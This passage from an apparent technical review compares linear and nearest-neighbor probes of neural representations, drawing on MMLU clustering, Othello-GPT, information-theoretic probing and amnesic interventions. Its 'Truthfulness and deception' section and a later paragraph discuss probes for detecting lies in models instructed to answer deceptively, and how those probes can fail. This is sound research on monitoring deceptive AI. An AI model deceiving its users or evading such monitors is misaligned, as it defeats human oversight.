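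In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of clustering to language models, using 9,181 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. They compared models that saw up to five solved examples in the prompt with models fine-tuned on such questions. With solved examples in the prompt, the early layers grouped questions mainly by subject, while in the fine-tuned models some large early clusters mixed many subjects. In both cases, any grouping by answer letter appeared in the second half of the network.

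With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's clusters matched the 57 subjects with an index of 0.82 after only three or four layers, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. Part of this may be simple text matching, because the examples came from a pool of five questions per subject, so all prompts on a subject contained the same five in some order. Text matching is a weaker explanation for why clusters for related subjects, such as medicine and biology, were also close to each other.

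The answer letters show how far a cluster measure and a linear one can diverge. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, and after fine-tuning 64.8%. In the fine-tuned model's later layers, the index for the correct answers reached about 0.25. That is close to the highest value we could expect. If the clusters matched the model's own answers perfectly, a fraction p of those answers were correct, and the errors were spread evenly over the other three letters, the index would be about

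(p² + (1 − p)²/3 − 1/4) / (3/4)

or 0.28 for p = 0.65. With examples in the prompt, the index stayed below 0.05, and a single cluster contained 70% of the questions in the last layers. Yet the model was just as accurate, and it chooses its answer by applying a linear map to the final, normalized representation. The letter was therefore linearly available at the output even though the later layers showed almost no clusters for it. As Doimo and colleagues explain, points can be on the correct side of a boundary and still lie so close to it that no gap separates the classes.

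This was less true of the larger Llama 3 70B, where the index reached 0.35 to 0.40 with examples in the prompt and 0.45 after fine-tuning. More confident models may have representations that lie farther from the boundaries, which should help neighbor probes too.

The same study helps explain why neighbor probes work in such large spaces. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 features per layer, but Doimo and colleagues estimate that the questions vary in only about 2 to 21 dimensions, depending on the layer and the prompt. In a 16-dimensional ball filled evenly with 9,181 points, the 16th nearest neighbor of the center is at about 67% of the radius. In 4,096 dimensions it would be at 99.8%, almost as far away as the farthest point. The estimated dimension peaked around layer 16, the same layer where Kantamneni and colleagues got the best probe scores on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. If both results hold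 for other data, the layers where linear probes work best may be among the hardest for neighbor probes.

The two kinds of measure agree more closely in BERT-base, where Zhou and Srikumar found that both the smallest gap between clusters and the accuracy of the best classifier rose through the layers and then fell.

Raw distances between class averages are less reliable evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) finds that the average representations of questions at different levels of cognitive difficulty are farther apart in deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and treats this as support for its linear probes. But activation vectors in such models usually get longer with depth, which would increase these distances even if the classes overlapped just as much, so the distances need to be compared with the spread within each class.

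### Othello: the same board with different labels

The choice of label can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only sequences of moves, not board states. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20%, while probes with a hidden layer got as low as 1.7%. The network therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

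In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg labeled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by color. With these labels, linear probes were almost always right. The network uses the same rules for both players, so whose piece it is matters more for predicting the next move than its color.

Color is a nonlinear function of these labels. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The color is then

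c = m·t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. If a layer stores m and t as two separate features, a linear probe can read m with a single weight. But c has the same pattern as the four clusters that no line can divide. The probe would succeed on color if it saw only positions with black to move, because t would then be constant.

A nearest-neighbor probe does not have this problem with the two features alone. If the four combinations of m and t form tight clusters, neighbors share both values and therefore the color. But a real layer has to store the entire board. Suppose it stores 60 squares as independent features of 1 or −1, all equally large, and the reference set has 100,000 random boards. The nearest stored board would still differ from the query on 13 or 14 squares on average, so one neighbor would be right about any given square only 77% to 78% of the time. A linear probe could ignore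 the other 59 features and make no errors. Positions from actual games are far from random, so the neighbor probe should do better on them.

The activations at the last word of a prompt may depend on its topic, grammar, length and language, but each of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets labels examples by only one property. A linear probe can give the other properties little weight, but they all affect which examples are nearest. This may be an important reason why logistic regression did so well on those datasets.

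### Truthfulness and deception

Researchers who look for signs of truth or deception inside language models mostly use linear probes, often alongside a simpler kind called a mass-mean probe. This takes the average representation of each class, μ₁ and μ₀, and uses their difference as the weights. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes one as a baseline for detecting lies. With the threshold halfway between the averages, it assigns each input to the closer one, because

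‖z − μ₀‖² − ‖z − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·z + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

and the right side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The mass-mean probe is therefore linear, but like a neighbor probe it depends on raw distances and cannot correct for features with misleading scales.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares the mass-mean probe with three other probes on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, the mass-mean probe did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse than the linear probes. The class averages therefore contain much of the useful information, and fitting the weights adds some more.

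A support vector machine with a radial kernel is closer to a neighbor probe. It scores an input by

Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b

which resembles a weighted vote of stored examples, except that training chooses how much each vote aᵢ counts. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used one to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.720 for a linear probe. On the paper's three-way classification of errors, the nonlinear probes brought no improvement. Distance-based information seems to have added little in this case, although a plain neighbor vote could still have scored lower than either.

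*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) directly compared linear and neighbor probes in a study of reasoning, using attention patterns, apparently instead of hidden representations. It tried to recover from a model's attention which parts of a problem the model used. The neighbor probe detected differences between tasks with more and less irrelevant information, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, stayed fairly low. The linear probe did better, but its lead shrank on harder tasks with more irrelevant information. The paper attributes this to attention collecting on the first tokens, which leaves less information in the other entries for either probe.

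For a deception detector, performance on unfamiliar data matters more than small differences on familiar data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained linear and nonlinear probes on true and false statements and tested them on altered versions. It concludes that the models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance, so a more flexible probe is unlikely to fix the problem on its own.

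*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a problem with labels similar to the one in Othello-GPT. Researchers often train truth probes on prompts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, then apply them where it has been told to deceive. In the training prompts, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe could learn either one, and training accuracy can't distinguish the two cases. On one version of the prompts, two linear probes were both perfect on held-out truthful examples, but on the same trials designed to separate the two answers, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080, far below chance.

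A nearest-neighbor probe with the same reference set would face the same ambiguity. Each stored label would be both the true answer and the prescribed one, so the geometry of the layer would determine whether a deceptive example's neighbors shared its true answer or its prescribed one. Adding examples where the two answers differ, labeled with the true answer, would help either probe more than changing k or the penalty.

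## Does a readable label mean that the network holds or uses the information?

A successful probe can support three different claims: that the representation contains information about the label, that a particular kind of predictor can extract that information, and that the network uses it. A layer can contain information about a label in a form that no simple predictor can extract, and a probe can predict a label that has no effect on the network's output.

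*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) draws similar distinctions in philosophy. On this account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behavior, and the state helps cause that behavior. A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but the map does not represent the ink because people don't use that information to navigate.

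### What a layer contains

The uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

which is one bit for a fair coin flip. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the representation Z reduces this uncertainty:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The definition assumes an ideal observer who knows all the true probabilities and has unlimited computing power. Information cannot increase from layer to layer, as we saw at the start, and this applies to information about a label too. If a network computes Z = f(X) from the input X, then

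I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

because anyone who has X can compute f(X) too. This is the data processing inequality.

Pimentel and colleagues use it to question the purpose of probing. Suppose the network is injective, meaning that two different sentences never get the same representation. Then an inverse function f⁻¹ can recover the sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; f(X)) ≥ I(Y; f⁻¹(f(X))) = I(Y; X)

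The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The network's representations of a sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would measure a property of the language, and we would learn nothing about the network from it.

In 2020 injectivity was only a plausible assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 and Llama, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the initial weights are random, two different prompts have different last-token representations with probability one after any finite number of training steps. The researchers found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also recovered exact prompts from a layer's states by trying candidate tokens at each position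 in turn until the state matched. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so it does not cover coarsely rounded activations or the ReLU units of a ResNet-50.

Injectivity also holds before training, so an untrained GPT-2 contains as much information about its text as a trained one. Li and colleagues' linear probe still did far better on the trained model, and mutual information cannot explain that difference. In a more extreme example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a table that assigns every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's representation of the sentence does.

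### Do neighbors measure what is present?

With unlimited labels, a nearest-neighbor probe does to some extent measure what information is present, while a linear probe measures what is accessible. If k grows at a suitable rate as labels are added, the nearest-neighbor probe's error approaches the Bayes error, and its vote shares approach the true class probabilities. Its loss then approaches H(Y | Z), which we can subtract from H(Y) to get the mutual information. A linear probe's loss approaches only the best loss that a weighted sum can reach.

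The distinction does not hold for a finite reference set. Suppose the integers in Hewitt and colleagues' table are random. All the label information is present, but the closest stored integers belong to arbitrary sentences, so a nearest-neighbor probe does no better than chance unless its reference set already contains the sentence being tested.

Real layers are less extreme, but the nearest-neighbor probe still depends on an assumption about nearby points. As a baseline, *$V_0$* (2026) predicts how well a language model will do on a new prompt by averaging its results on the most similar earlier prompts. The paper describes this as a local estimate of information, which assumes that performance is constant among nearby prompts and becomes unreliable when examples are sparse. So with finite data, both probes measure how accessible the information is, each under its own assumption about the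 geometry.

A linear probe can also give better evidence that the information is present. The probe with the smaller loss gives the tighter lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the label, and the linear probe probably has the smaller loss on datasets where logistic regression predicts better than nearest neighbors.

Even strong probes can underestimate how much information a representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fixed word vectors and estimated that BERT's vectors held less information about parts of speech in six languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. If BERT's vectors identify the word, as the paper assumes, they must hold at least as much of this information as the fixed vectors. The paper attributes the lower estimates to limited training data.

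### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with one who has to choose from a stated family of predictors, V. The usable information about Y in Z is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss, −log₂ p(y | z), that any predictor in V can reach when it has z as input. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without z. The family V must include predictors that ignore z, so that the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) is never negative. A linear probe meets this condition because its weights on z can all be zero.

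For a numerical example, take the four clusters that no line can divide, treat each as a single point, and make them unequal in size. The positive cluster at (1, 1) has 40% of the examples and the one at (−1, −1) has 10%. The two negative clusters, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have 25% each. Half the labels are positive, so H_V(Y) is one bit, and because the position determines the label, the mutual information is one bit too. The best linear probe gives these probabilities:

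| Cluster | True label | Share of examples | Predicted probability of "+" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 40% | 77% | 0.37 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | − | 50% | 36% | 0.65 |
| (−1, −1) | + | 10% | 9% | 3.50 |

The average loss is 0.83 bits, so the linearly usable information is 0.17 bits out of one. The probe is still 90% accurate because only the smallest cluster gets the wrong label. With four equal clusters, the linearly usable information would be zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high mutual information with a label but little linearly usable information about it.

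If the next layer computes the product of the two features, the linearly usable information rises to one bit. The data processing inequality does not apply to usable information, so computation can create it. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. A coded message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the plain text. A probe's improvement from layer to layer measures this kind of gain.

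Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, whose estimates are unreliable for high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove that for a family of limited complexity, such as linear predictors with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

Many studies compare a layer with a baseline, such as the word embeddings that enter the network, by subtracting the baseline probe's score from the layer probe's. This can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose a layer encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words are unambiguous, so the layer scores lower than the embeddings, even though it provides the information they lack about ambiguous words.

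Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, avoids this by giving the probe both inputs:

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

Conditional probing trains one linear probe on the word's embedding joined to the layer's representation and another on the embedding joined to a vector of zeros, then subtracts the first loss from the second. For parts of speech in ELMo, the ordinary difference between a probe on the layer alone and a probe on the embedding alone is 0.20 bits for the first layer above the embeddings and 0.16 for the second. The conditional values are 0.22 and 0.20, so half the gap between the layers came from information that was already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in later layers, but the information missing from the embeddings remained accessible much deeper into the network. Conditioning changed nothing for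 named entities and sentiment. The method also makes layers easier to compare than selectivity does, because the probe always has the word's embedding, however hard the word is to recognize from the layer.

Conditioning is harder with a nearest-neighbor probe. Joining B to Z adds their squared distances,

‖b₁ − b₂‖² + ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

and the vote can't ignore either term. A useful layer could then lower the score just by changing which examples are close. One solution is to multiply B by a factor chosen on validation data. Another is to let only stored occurrences of the same word vote, then compare the result with that word's overall label frequencies. This tests directly what the context adds, but only for words with many stored occurrences.

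### Fitting neighbors into the theory

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in a fixed family, but a nearest-neighbor probe with a given reference set, k and distance measure is a single predictor. We could make a family from the votes for every k on a list, plus constant predictions so that the observer can ignore the input. The result would still depend on which labeled examples are in the reference set, so it would not describe the representation and the label alone. Letting the reference set vary as well would make the family far too large, because a single-neighbor rule with enough freely placed and labeled points can approximate almost any function. Usable information would then be essentially the same as mutual information.

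A better fit is the Bayesian version that Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose, because it depends on the N labeled examples d_N that the probe has seen:

I(Z → Y | d_N) = H(Y | d_N) − H(Y | Z, d_N)

Both terms are expected losses on new data, for an observer who starts with prior beliefs and updates them on d_N. With unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, the value approaches the mutual information if the observer's family includes the true relationship, and the usable information if it doesn't. With little data it can be negative, because a misleading prediction has a higher loss than a guess from the label frequencies. When Pimentel and Cotterell tested grammatical relations between English words with few examples, vectors from BERT-like models gave negative information, while the smaller fastText vectors gave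 positive information. They attribute the negative values to overfitting with the higher-dimensional vectors.

For a nearest-neighbor probe, d_N is simply the reference set. Adding a constant α to each class's votes, as in the online code described earlier, gives the beliefs of an observer who treats the k neighbors as the only relevant data. Suppose two classes are equally common, the features are useless, k = 1 and α = 1. The neighbor's label gets a probability of 2/3 and is right half the time, so the loss is

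½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.085 bits

Guessing without the features gives a loss of one bit, so the information is −0.085 bits. This matches a two-class version of Pimentel and Cotterell's illustration, in which an observer wrongly expects two unrelated variables to agree. Storing more examples would not remove the penalty as long as k stays at 1.

### Does the network use it?

None of these quantities involves the network's output. Researchers train the probe separately, after the network has been trained. Belinkov therefore stresses that the probe's score shows a correlation between the representation and the label, but doesn't show whether the label matters for the network's predictions. Belinkov's review describes a test in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where every example had the same value of some property. The property could not help with the task, but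 probes could learn to predict it from the networks' representations.

To test use, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's final representations in four steps:

1. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. They projected the representations onto the directions that the classifier ignores.
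3. They repeated both steps until a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They passed the result to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so its accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

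| Property | Most common label | Linear probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
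| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The linear probe's accuracy on phrase boundaries is about 25 percentage points above guessing, but removing the boundary information does not harm BERT's performance at all. BERT may have used this information in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. Across the six properties, probe accuracy has almost no correlation with the damage from removal. With only six properties, though, a rank correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant.

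The large drops at the top of the table are less convincing. BERT-base has 768 features, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions does almost as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the first three tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, using methods that need to remove only one direction per class. With LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.8% for grammatical relations, 71.0% for the 45 tags and 90.2% for the 12 tags. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher. When they reran the original method, random directions did more damage than the targeted ones in two of the three tests. BERT's output layer therefore seems to depend on these properties, but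 much less than the original figures implied.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked these by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly they affect the model's "True" or "False" output. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller in five repeated runs, which averaged 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The small effect of the probe-only features is more informative than the larger effect of the shared ones, which is partly built in because one ranking selects for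 an effect on the output.

Probe accuracy can also be low on activations that affect a network's output and high on activations that don't. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts shapes, using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They took an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them erased. Copying the remaining shape's middle-layer activations from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the count from one to two, although linear probes predicted the count poorly from the activations of such image patches. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on these patches, but copying their activations had no effect. After the last attention step, copying can't have an effect because the classifier uses only the class token, which the image patches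 can no longer influence.

A probe that finds the right direction may not show which layers the direction matters in. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested a single direction that separates visual from linguistic content in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe along this direction was informative at every layer from 0 to 15, but intervening on it mattered far more at layer 5 than at any other layer.

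### A direction or a set of examples

Interventions are easy to design with a linear probe because its weights define a direction. For two classes, let w be the difference between their weights. The experimenter can remove that direction from a representation,

z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

or add a multiple of w to push the representation toward one class. In the example with cats and dogs, w points along (1, −1), and removing it moves the new image from (2, 1.5) to (1.75, 1.75), exactly on the boundary. The three cats and three dogs end up on the same three points, so a nearest-neighbor probe can't tell them apart either.

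Removal doesn't always work this well. With four clusters of equal size, both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so a method based on class means removes nothing, and a nearest-neighbor probe still predicts every label correctly. Running a nearest-neighbor probe after the removal is therefore a way to check for leftover nonlinear information with little compute.

A nearest-neighbor probe supplies examples rather than a single direction between classes, since that direction may differ around every query. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) lists this as one reason the method is popular, because the neighbors are evidence people can inspect. If the neighbors of a dog photograph all show lawns, the probe may be relying on the background. The examples could also be used in a causal test, because activation patching needs only a second input. An experimenter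 could replace a representation with that of the nearest example from another class. But this would change everything that differs between the two inputs, so a change in the output might have nothing to do with the label.

### Do later layers need linear features?

People usually care about linear readability because later parts of a transformer begin by applying linear maps. Attention multiplies the representations by matrices to form queries, keys and values, each feed-forward block starts with a weight matrix, and the final layer computes logits from weighted sums. Any of these could extract a linearly readable label in one step.

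Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that if a linear map extracts a feature in every context, the relevant information must always lie in the same subspace. But the theorem applies only to features that a linear map can extract, so it can't show that the features a network uses are linearly extractable.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In runs from some random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a nonlinear output layer, unlike a linear one, doesn't require the answer to be linearly readable from the hidden states.

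Most layers of a transformer feed into nonlinear components, and a linear first step does not limit these to linearly readable labels. In the four-cluster example, two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are enough:

ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂) = |z₁ + z₂|

This is 2 at the centers of both positive clusters and 0 at the centers of both negative ones. Although each unit starts with a weighted sum, together the units recover a label that no linear probe can read. So if a linear probe fails to read a label, that is weak evidence that the next block can't use it.

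Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that receives the representation, so that it estimates how much information that component could extract. For a linear output layer, the probe is linear. For attention, they trained a new attention head to predict the tree of grammatical links between a sentence's words. They estimated that an English sentence has 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. When they forced the head to use the same matrix for queries and keys, which makes its similarity symmetric, the best result was only 23 bits.

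The principle still concerns only what a component could use. BERT's attention heads did not produce weights that resembled syntax trees, although several heads together might. Matching a feed-forward block would also require a probe with thousands of hidden units, which can memorize a great deal.

The weighted nearest-neighbor vote also has a counterpart in attention. Both apply a softmax to similarities and use the results to weight an average. In the vote, the stored representations act as keys and their labels as values. An attention head, however, compares only tokens in the current input, using learned matrices. A language model with labeled examples in its prompt could carry out something like the vote, but an image classifier has no access to the 1.28 million labeled photographs that a nearest-neighbor probe searches.
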